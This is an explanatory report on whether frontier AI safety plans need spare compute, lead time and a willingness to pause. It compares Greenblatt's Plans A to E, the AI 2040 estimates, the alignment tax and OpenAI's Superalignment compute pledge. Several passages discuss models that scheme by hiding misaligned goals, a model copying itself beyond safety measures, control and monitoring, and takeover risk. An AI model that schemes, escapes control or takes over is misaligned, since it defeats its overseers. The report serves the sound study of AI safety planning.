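# Do AI safety plans depend on spare compute, lead time and a willingness to pause?

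## What is slack, and why would a safety plan need it?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Most published plans for how these frontier developers could safely build much more capable systems include some version of this scenario. The leading developer tests a new model and gets a worrying result while a rival is a few months behind. The developer has promised to slow down in such a case, work on the problem, and continue only when it has a solution.

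Whether it can keep that promise depends on its slack, which is the resources it can devote to safety without losing a position it is unwilling to give up. Those resources may be computing power, time, or the freedom to stop.

In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. This was a mild case because the pause covered only the internal use of one model. Halting work on the next model as well would have set OpenAI back much further and helped its rivals.

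Some people inside the industry now want room for larger delays. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world may need the option to gain time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work.

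### What safety work consumes

The main input to AI development is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a frontier laboratory, divides compute among serving paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. All three compete for the same chips.

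Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts a large network until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing programs, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Capability gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

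The next stage is internal use, or "internal deployment". Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defines this as access for the developing organisation only. Staff test the model at this stage and can also use it to help develop its successor. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this stage usually lasts weeks or months, and that it lasted at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The last stage is public release.

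A developer can pause any one of these activities and carry on with the others. If it delays only the release, it can keep using the model and training the next one, so capability keeps rising out of public view. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this because a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and react to what is coming.

Most of the plans address the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. At the extreme, misaligned systems could gain lasting control against human wishes, and the probability of that outcome is called takeover risk. Safety researchers try to train models to have the intended goals, understand what happens inside them, and detect the ones that are misaligned.

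This work uses compute. Anthropic has described a procedure in which researchers audit a model several times during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the later training as far as necessary and try again, and every rewind means paying for some of the training twice. Other safety measures use compute for as long as the model runs, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes, monitoring being the obvious example. (The AI Futures Project is a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy.)

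Safety work also takes calendar time, and money can shorten that time only so much. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The outside evaluation group METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented window among recent models at the time.

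### Compute, lead and willingness

A developer's slack has three parts, which people often treat as one even though a developer can have some without the others. The first is compute that the developer could move to safety work. The second is its lead, meaning the number of months a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability. The third is its willingness to stop, or at least slow down, when there is reason to.

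A very rich company that is level with two competitors can easily afford chips for safety research, but it cannot hold back a model for three months without falling three months behind. A smaller company might have a lead and be willing to pause, but have promised nearly all its chips to customers. It would then have time for safety experiments but few chips to run them on.

The distinction that matters most in practice is between having slack and being willing to use it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two extremes. A "rushed reasonable developer" worries about the right risks but has limited time, for example because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks it must not catch up. Under "limited political will", the developer gives the risks a lower priority than the people worried about them do. *Ten people on the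 inside*, an earlier essay by the same author, says it is quite plausible that a company with a clear lead would be irresponsible in this way, so a company could have a year's lead and use none of it to reduce the risks.

What would help depends on whether the developer is rushed or unwilling. A safety method that takes fewer resources helps a rushed developer immediately, because that developer will reduce risk as much as its resources allow. An unwilling developer acts when staff, regulators or the public press it to, so it has reason to choose measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk the most.

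Willingness also varies in degree. *What's the short timeline plan?* imagines a laboratory that will follow any plan that delays it by no more than three months. Even with an eight-month lead, that laboratory could use only three months. A developer may also be willing to do some things but not others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, but he also calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much will and lead time they assume.

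### The safety tax

How much slack a developer needs depends on the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the extra time, compute or lost performance that comes with building a system safely rather than without precautions. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to build the unsafe version. At the maximum, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness. Between these extremes, Christiano thought people could either find the will to accept the tax or do research to lower it.

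Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the product worse, and Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch easily. A development tax is the cost of the alignment work itself. Leike roughly guessed that this was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The third part is delay. OpenAI took about nine months to turn the pretrained GPT-3 into an acceptable model, and by the time Leike wrote, a team reusing the same data and code could do it in three.

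Those figures show that the tax can fall quickly with practice, but they describe the alignment of chatbots, and Leike warned that the methods would stop working once models did things that people struggle to check. The tax can also differ between uses. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests reserving expensive, specialised agents for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. A developer working that way might face a very high tax on those tasks and hardly any on the rest.

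### A lead as a fixed budget

A simple hypothetical example shows how a laboratory can use its lead for safety work. Suppose that a rival advances by one month of progress every month. The leader has kept the same pace but now moves a share *s* of its research compute from capability to safety. If its speed falls in proportion, to 1 − *s*, the gap shrinks by *s* months each month, and a lead of *L* months is gone after *L*/*s* months. By then the leader has done *s* × *L*/*s* = *L* months' worth of safety work, measured in months of the laboratory's entire research compute.

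The share has dropped out. With a three-month lead the figures are as follows.

| Share moved to safety | Months until the rival draws level | Safety work, in laboratory-months | Leader's capability gain by then, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full stop) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 25% | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |

On these assumptions, a developer that uses up its lead on safety, letting rivals catch up, gets the same amount of safety work done however quickly it does so. A developer that advertises a year of heavy safety investment may do no more safety work than one that stops for three months. The pace does affect which models the researchers study. If the developer stops completely, all three laboratory-months go into the system that caused the alarm. If it gives safety a 25 percent share, the researchers spread those months over systems that become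 nine months more advanced during the year.

If *L* is zero, any safety work that slows capability immediately puts the developer behind. The developer can still do safety work that doesn't slow capability, or choose to fall behind. Formal models of AI races start from this pressure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), for example, treats safety testing as a tax on the progress of whoever does it.

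### Where the example breaks

The weakest assumption is probably that speed falls in proportion to compute. Research usually has diminishing returns, and in Gan's scenario its speed follows the square root of compute, so four times the chips give twice the speed. In the example, the leader's speed then becomes √(1 − *s*) and the total safety work becomes *L*(1 + √(1 − *s*)), which now depends on the share. A full stop still yields 3 laboratory-months. With a 25 percent share, the lead lasts about 22 months and yields 5.6 laboratory-months, and the yield approaches 6 as the share becomes very small.

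Safety research has diminishing returns too. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory learns something just by watching its models in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 percent to 100 percent then speeds up learning only about 2.7 times. On these assumptions, a laboratory learns as much in a three-month full stop as in eight months at the 5 percent share, and as much in a year at 25 percent as in nineteen months at 5 percent. Gan chose these curves to illustrate the problem, and nobody has measured the real ones. If Gan's curves are roughly right, a developer gets more from a lead by using it up gradually than by stopping completely.

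Safety testing also needs calendar time. At twenty business days, or about four weeks, per round, a three-month stop has room for about three rounds in which each depends on the results of the last, and a year has room for about thirteen. Extra chips would let evaluators run more tests within a round, but wouldn't help when they need one result before they can design the next test.

Some safety work slows a developer less than the example assumes, because it also improves the product. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to the raw model. In one comparison, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, so the tax there was negative. Such work makes a lead last longer, but it also makes it harder to measure the resources devoted to safety, since a developer can classify the same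 experiment as safety or product work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could tell them apart.

The rival in the example advances at the same pace whatever the leader does, but real rivals copy the leader, so they slow down when it stops. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. Theft, by contrast, shortens a lead. If a rival can steal a developer's model soon after training, the developer has very little lead, however far ahead its own research is.

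The largest complication is AI that does AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. As progress speeds up, each month of lead means a larger gap in capability. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months after software engineering is fully automated, and models pass through the upper half of the capability range in the last three. A developer that gives up three months of lead therefore loses a small capability advantage early in that period, but half the range near the end.

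The same feedback could speed up safety research. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, reasons that the necessary tax rises if developers automate capability research before safety research, and falls if they automate safety research first. Capability research may well be automated first, since it is easier to score. Cotton-Barratt tentatively places the peak of the tax at mildly to moderately superhuman systems, when AI is strong enough to be dangerous and the automation of research is still uneven.

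If so, a developer would want to keep its lead for that stretch. The AI Futures Project also holds that late months are worth more, partly because smarter models can help with the safety work. But if a developer waits, its government may change its mind, or it may pass the dangerous point before everyone agrees that the point is near. Racing ahead doesn't reliably preserve the lead either. If security is poor but improving, a developer that moves at full speed now could lose its lead because a rival steals its models.

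## Which published plans assume slack, and how much do they ask for?

Published safety plans assume anywhere from about ten years of slack to none. In October 2025 Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, laid out Plans A to E, ordered from the most political will behind safety to the least. Most other plans fit somewhere in that range.

### Plans A to E

In Plan A, governments cooperate closely enough to hold AI progress to a slow, controlled pace for about ten years, and developers invest heavily in safety throughout. The slack comes from governments' willingness to bind themselves and each other. No company needs a lead, because its rivals have to slow down too.

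In Plan B, the United States government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety. The government must therefore be willing to give up the lead it gained, which many officials who favour gaining one would oppose.

Plan C depends on a single company, the leading developer, which is two to nine months ahead of its nearest rival and uses that time to address misalignment. It aims for a quick and possibly rough handoff to AI systems, which then do safety research and make decisions largely without human checking. The plan requires both the lead and executives who are willing to let competitors catch up.

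Under Plan D the company is unwilling, but a small team inside it has limited compute and tries to get as much safety research as it can out of the company's AI systems, so that the eventual handoff is at least plausibly safe. The team needs some chips and access to the models, but no lead time. Under Plan E hardly anyone makes an effort, and Greenblatt thinks the useful thing to do is build political will.

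Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, though these figures are one researcher's judgement. Despite the low risk under Plan A, Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

More estimates followed in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Greenblatt and five others. It recommends a version of Plan A in which an agreement between America and China delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans in every field) from 2030 to 2040. Eli Lifland, one of the five, compared the plans in a supplement, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out the results. The takeover risks below are Lifland's median estimates if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. "Takeoff" is the time between AI that can automate coding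 and AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Takeover risk | Chance that it happens, across five authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
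| C | Leading company slows down by at least a month | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Near-full-speed race with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland has very little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely.

From Plan D to Plan C, takeoff lengthens by about five weeks and takeover risk falls by 15 points. Five weeks of extra research could hardly account for a drop that large. A company willing to give up part of its lead presumably also takes the danger seriously in other ways, such as giving safety staff more chips or acting on their warnings. If so, the estimate for Plan C reflects the company's willingness at least as much as the extra time, and a developer forced to take the same five weeks might benefit much less.

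The authors, who worked on the same document for about a year, also disagree about the risk of takeover. For Plan C, Greenblatt estimates it at about 20 percent, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo at roughly 70 percent. That 50-point range is not far short of the 68 points between Greenblatt's own highest and lowest estimates across the plans. For Plan D, Greenblatt's estimate is 45 percent and Kokotajlo's is 90 percent.

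Even for Plan A, the newer estimates of takeover risk range from 19 to 30 percent, depending on the author, well above Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of 7 percent. This is probably partly because the newer figures also cover attempts at the plan that go badly.

Lifland's supplement is also unusual in estimating the compute. It gives Plan D 500,000 H100-years of safety compute and 200 researcher-years, where an H100-year is the work one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year. Plan A gets 100 billion H100-years and a million researcher-years. Its takeoff is only about six times as long as Plan D's, so the extra time can't account for most of the 200,000-fold increase in compute. The scenario has the world's stock of chips growing to the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034. Plan A therefore assumes that governments can restrain AI research for years while companies keep building data centres very quickly.

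### How a company would spend its lead

The most detailed account of Plan C is the alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and Larsen wrote to accompany the scenario. They describe the roadmap as a very rough draft. A co-author noted in an online discussion of *AI 2040* that it assumes much less lead time than Plan A does.

The roadmap starts with a responsible company whose rivals will overtake it within 1 to 12 months unless it keeps advancing. The company's leaders would slow down for several months to reduce takeover risk. But they lean towards continuing, and would accept a large chance of takeover for a better chance of winning.

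The company is in a preparation phase until AI either more than triples the research labour available for AI development or can do virtually all of a senior research engineer's job. From then on, the company has to take seriously the possibility that its models are scheming, which means hiding misaligned goals until they can act on them. It still uses the models for safety research, but under what researchers call control measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, which are meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned.

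The company keeps raising capability until its AI could, with more alignment work, take over both AI research and safety research from people. It then stops raising capability and uses most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy enough for a handoff. It saves a little of the lead because the AI systems in charge after the handoff will also need time to proceed safely.

The company stops so late because safety researchers get more out of the later months, when they can also study models closer to the dangerous ones. But before it stops, it has to run increasingly capable models that may be scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen think it should usually accept some risk of losing control during that period in exchange for more time before the handoff. With an unusually long lead, it could stop earlier and still have enough time left. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models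 and algorithms, American companies could move at China's pace and lose almost none of their lead.

The amount of work that fits into the pause depends on how much AI speeds up safety research. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that if AI multiplies the pace of AI research by *r*, it multiplies the pace of safety research by *r* to the power 0.6, because safety work is more confused and its results are harder to check. As *r* rises from 3 to 15, the safety multiplier rises from about 1.9 to 5.1, and Greenblatt expects it to average about 3 over that period.

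Larsen's 80 percent range for *r* when the company stops is 5 to 100. By the same rule, safety research would go 2.6 to 16 times faster than without AI help, so a three-month pause would yield about eight months to four years of research at the unassisted pace. The upper end is probably too high, since Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind at higher levels. Eight months of research is not much for a field that has not yet agreed on how to tell whether a model is scheming.

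Most of the work during the pause is trial and error. Researchers test whether their control measures would stop a hostile model. They build models with known flaws to see which treatments remove them. They also write behavioural tests and train the model against them without letting it merely learn the tests. Each of these tasks takes repeated cycles, and the roadmap lists slow cycles as one way the plan could fail. The company might have a workable method and still run out of time before completing enough cycles.

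The need for slack continues after the handoff. If the AI systems find a way to align their successors but the method has a high safety tax, sharing it won't help, because competitors in a hurry won't adopt it. A leader that uses it may be overtaken. The roadmap's remaining options are to outpace competitors despite the tax, to sabotage them, or to get governments to restrain them. If the tax is low, the leader can share the method and most of this difficulty goes away.

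Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect Plan C to provide a high degree of safety. The roadmap says misaligned takeover is arguably its most likely outcome, which is much closer to Larsen's estimate of 70 percent than to Greenblatt's 20. They present Plan C as the best use of limited resources, but expect companies to behave considerably less reasonably in practice. They guess that companies will push capability past the stopping point, and that a handoff will happen by default once people can no longer follow what the AI systems are doing.

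The scenario's own account of Plan C, as Hamamoto retells it, is similar. The leading American company pauses reluctantly, its competitors catch up, and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can devote 20 percent of their compute to safety and stay comfortably ahead of China, and the race resumes. The scenario rates the plan as better than Plan D but still bad, because a few months is too little time for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

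### Companies' plans to automate safety research

The idea of having AI do most of the safety research predates Greenblatt's ladder. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a very large amount of compute, and use it to align more capable systems.

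To get there, the researchers needed a training method that works even when people can't judge a model's output themselves, partly by having other AI systems help. They would check the model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and examining its internal workings. Then they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their checks caught them.

OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date, a fixed quantity that would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. It did not specify a lead or a pause. The four-year deadline applied to the safety researchers, and nothing tied the pace of capability research to it. If models too capable for people to supervise had arrived after three years, the strategy would have worked only if OpenAI had waited another year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months.

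Google DeepMind published a much longer technical plan in April 2025. *Addressing Misalignment*, a web outline of the part on misaligned systems, lists two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and restrict its access, so that a misaligned one can do little harm. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, supports both.

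A company could use most of these techniques without any lead. Michael Dickens argues in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay drafted soon after Google's plan appeared and finished about a year later, that the plan depends on slack because Google mostly postpones dealing with much more capable systems until it understands them better. That works only if there is enough time to develop protections after a dangerous ability appears. Google also intends to use AI to help align later AI, so it would have to give enough compute to alignment research when other uses, such as speeding up AI development, would be more profitable.

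Google's plan explicitly assumes that capability will not jump discontinuously. Dickens reads the plan as also requiring time and compute, but neither requirement comes with a figure. Even without jumps, there might not be enough time, because capability could rise smoothly with each unit of research and still rise very fast from month to month if AI systems multiplied the research a company does.

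Anthropic's procedure of auditing a model and rewinding its training leaves a similar gap, because researchers who keep failing in the same way are supposed to change plans, which would take time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The companies mostly have plans for reaching AI that could help them find such a plan, and they will have to search for it in whatever time is left.

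### What fits into three months?

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research considers a laboratory that expects to have AI that can replace a top researcher by 2027 and accepts a delay of at most three months. Hobbhahn assumes that nobody will stop racing and that today's safety methods will improve without any major breakthrough, and then looks for the least that such a laboratory must achieve.

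He concludes that the laboratory must do two things. First, it must secure its models and research secrets at level 4 or higher on a five-level scale, which roughly means that it could defeat most ordinary operations by the best state hackers. Otherwise a thief, or the model itself, could copy the model to a place where none of the safety measures apply. Second, it must make sure that the first AI to speed up alignment research considerably, say tenfold, isn't successfully scheming, so that researchers could use it to help align the next one.

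Some of Hobbhahn's measures need almost no slack. Simple probes that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception use very little extra compute, and a company could run thousands of them at once. The company would have to pay a team to build and tune the probes, but this work wouldn't cause any delay.

Other measures are expensive. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and Hobbhahn wants developers to keep that reasoning readable and honest, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and raises the cost of high-stakes ones up to fivefold. Both increases are far above the 10 percent performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Hobbhahn acknowledges that a company that won't pause for more than three months might refuse these costs as well. He also wants companies to do about a hundred times as much work on control as Redwood Research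 had done, and to do it on their most advanced systems.

The plan also depends on what happens once the first trustworthy system exists. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, the laboratory uses it largely for safety research and does a hundred years' worth of human work in less than a year. At that speed, three months would yield more than 25 years of work. At the average speed-up of 3 that Greenblatt expects for the earlier part of the roadmap, three months would yield nine months of work. Whether a three-month limit is tolerable or hopeless depends largely on which speed is closer to the truth, and the gap between them is far larger than the gap between a lead of three months and one of twelve.

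Even the fast version requires a good deal of willingness from the laboratory and the government. Hobbhahn assumes, among other things, that the laboratory's leaders would use their best system for safety research. In his plan, the United States government also protects the project against spies and keeps its strongest models away from the public. He calls his list of measures nowhere near sufficient, and published it mainly to get others to write better ones.

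### Plans as chains of conditions

Dickens objects that nearly all of these plans are sequences of steps, each of which works only under some condition, so the entire plan fails if one condition is false. He counts eight conditions in Google's plan and says he could have listed more, though he considers it the best plan that any frontier developer had published when he wrote the draft.

Two of the eight are the requirements for time and compute. Three others are that capability improves fairly predictably, that somebody can tell which level is dangerous, and that tests reveal dangerous abilities when a model has them. The remaining three are that the AI helping with alignment is itself aligned (or that people can catch it or work safely with it if it isn't), that AI good enough to solve alignment is not yet an existential threat, and that AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

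Eight independent conditions that are each 90 percent likely have a 43 percent chance of all holding. At 95 percent each, the chance is 66 percent. For the whole plan to have an 80 percent chance, each condition would have to be about 97 percent likely, and few people would be that confident that Google will be generous with compute in the future.

The conditions are probably not independent, though, so the plan is more likely to succeed than multiplying their probabilities suggests. If AI progress is slow and steady, it is more likely that tests keep up, that protections arrive in time, and that the AI helping with alignment is still weak enough to supervise. In the extreme case where the same circumstances determine all eight conditions, the plan's chance of success is 90 percent.

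Dickens recommends combining several measures that work under different conditions, so that some still hold when others fail. He credits Google for including a second line of defence in case the first fails. He considers *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) the broadest published plan. It covers four possible futures and how to reach a good outcome in each. The future it prefers, by Dickens's account, is "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work and may then declare a global moratorium. Dickens thinks this option depends on the fewest conditions, but one of them is that governments agree to it, which few people who write such plans think likely.

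Holden Karnofsky's earlier essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, offers one reply to the objection. He argues that the word "plan" is misleading because it suggests that people will certainly fail unless they hit several targets in a row. He thinks there is a fair chance of avoiding AI takeover even if safety efforts hardly grow, and that alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies and information security would each improve the odds, whether or not the others succeed. On this view, a missing condition lowers the odds somewhat but doesn't guarantee failure. This is much less reassuring to someone who thinks takeover is the default, because small improvements to a very low chance of success leave it low.

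A similar exchange took place over Plan A, the plan recommended in the AI Futures Project's scenario. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a roundup by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, records that Hobbhahn first thought too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is and called it a good plan. Greenblatt answered that Plan A would still do a lot of good if governments carried out only part of it, since verification and strong research transparency would help a lot by themselves. Plan C would also do some good if carried out only in part. A company that meant to give up six months of its lead but gives up only two has still done two months of work, although it may then reach the handoff with systems that nobody should trust.

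Using several safety measures helps less when they share a weak point. If three measures each have an independent 50 percent chance of working, and any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. But if all three also require the developer to hold back a model while researchers finish their work, and there is a 40 percent chance that it will, the combined chance drops to 35 percent. Adding more measures with the same requirement can never raise it above 40 percent.

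Several of the plans above have this weakness. Google's two lines of defence work under different technical conditions, but both take chips and time to build. The roadmap's control measures and its methods for preventing scheming can back each other up, but a company that skips the pause loses much of the benefit of both. A broad plan in Dickens's sense would include some measures that work when the developer is rushed and some that work when it is unwilling to pause.

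A reader of Dickens's essay suggested one such measure: writing many stories and essays about well-behaved AI and adding them to the training data. This takes few resources and doesn't interfere with other work, though the reader doubted it would have much effect. Another reader doubted that real breadth is possible, arguing that every route involves a series of AI systems that each align a more capable successor. In this reader's view, the chance of success at each step depends on the size of the step and how much time the system has, so spending more time on one step leaves less for the others. The reader also thought that mistakes in training can lower the odds much more easily than research can raise them.

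### The requirements side by side

The table gives figures only where the plans or the 2026 comparison do. In the last column, "slow down" includes holding back a model until protections are ready.

| Plan | Compute for safety | Lead or delay | Who must be willing to stop or slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 billion H100-years, by Lifland's estimate | About 10 years of delay; no lead needed | Governments, including those of the US and China |
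| Plan B | No figure | Lead of 1 to 3 years | US government |
| Plan C | No figure; 20% of companies' compute in the *AI 2040* story | Lead of 2 to 9 months (1 to 12 in the roadmap) | Leaders of the leading company |
| Plan D | A small team's allotment; at least 1% of resources in the 2026 version | None | Nobody |
| Plan E | Almost none | None | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Superalignment strategy | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | Four years of research; no lead specified | OpenAI, if the research ran late (not stated) |
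| Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan | Enough to speed up alignment research; no figure | Enough time to develop protections; no figure | Google, if protections were not ready (implied) |
| Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan | Up to twice the running cost for ordinary uses, five times for high-stakes ones | Delay of at most 3 months | The laboratory, for those 3 months |
| Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch and Halt" | No figure | No lead needed | Governments worldwide |

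## Have developers spent the compute on safety that they promised?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team. According to people who knew the team's work, the team never got close to the promised amount. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the promise, because the company never specified exactly how much compute it meant, when it would provide it or who would get it. AI companies have published more about their compute since then, but not enough for an outsider to check a promise like this one.

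### What the Superalignment team got

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence. It called its new team for this work its main bet in basic research, but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

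In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left within days of each other. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Sutskever was friendlier, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other research groups.

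Four days after Leike's statement, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation based on half a dozen anonymous sources. These sources said the team's quarterly compute budget was always far below 20 percent. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

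Leike said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and found it harder and harder to do its research. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after a staff revolt. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sutskever no longer helped run the team after that November, and the sources thought nobody else on it had enough influence to get the compute that had been publicly pledged.

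In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, described in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). According to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the programming news site daily.dev, the investigation gave a more precise figure, finding that the team received only 1 to 2 percent of compute. That fits what Fortune's sources said, although it is unclear which total the percentage refers to.

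### Twenty percent of what?

The team did not know how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, with most of the promised compute in the fourth. The first option would be four times as much compute as either of the others. "Secured" was vague too, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

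The pledge was also for a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company has grown much larger since. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute roughly triples every year (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

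If the company's stock of chips has grown as fast as its spending, 20 percent of the 2023 stock shrinks as follows.

| Date | OpenAI's compute (July 2023 = 1) | 20% of the 2023 stock, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1 | 20% |
| May 2024 | 2.5 | 8% |
| July 2024 | 3 | 6.7% |
| July 2025 | 9 | 2.2% |
| July 2026 | 27 | 0.7% |
| July 2027 | 81 | 0.25% |

The true shares are probably even smaller, since a dollar buys more computing power each year.

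At the same growth rate, OpenAI would use about 73 times as much compute over the four years as its 2023 stock could supply in one year. Giving the safety team 20 percent of that one-year supply each year would total 0.8 of it, or about 1.1 percent of everything OpenAI would use. Giving the team 5 percent each year would total 0.2 of the one-year supply, or about 0.3 percent of everything used. If OpenAI gave the team nothing until the final year and then provided the same 0.2, that would take only about 0.4 percent of that year's compute.

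So the promise was hard to keep at first and became very easy later. But safety researchers can't wait until then for their compute. A team that is supposed to solve a problem in four years needs early experiments to decide which later ones are worth running, and compute that arrives in the last year comes too late for that.

By the time the team disbanded, OpenAI could have kept even the most generous version of the promise with about 8 percent of its chips. This suggests that the team's problem was the company's willingness to provide compute more than its ability to, since OpenAI's leaders valued other uses for the chips more.

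### Did OpenAI break the pledge?

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that it was still keeping its commitment, and that it had promised the compute to safety efforts across the company over several years, not to one team.

The original wording partly supports this. OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it expected many teams to contribute. The four-year period runs until July 2027. If OpenAI was free to save most of the compute for the end, it had not broken the literal pledge by December 2026, whatever happened to the Superalignment team.

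But the letter also broadened the purpose from aligning superintelligence to "AI safety". OpenAI had distinguished the two in 2023, when it described the new effort as additional to its work on current models. Under the broader description, it could count compute spent on a filter that stops ChatGPT from helping with a crime, even though such a filter does little to help align superintelligence.

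Critics answered that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge, even if not the letter. It had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and people inside and outside the company took the compute to be mainly for the team. OpenAI then refused the team's requests without a plan for when it would provide the compute.

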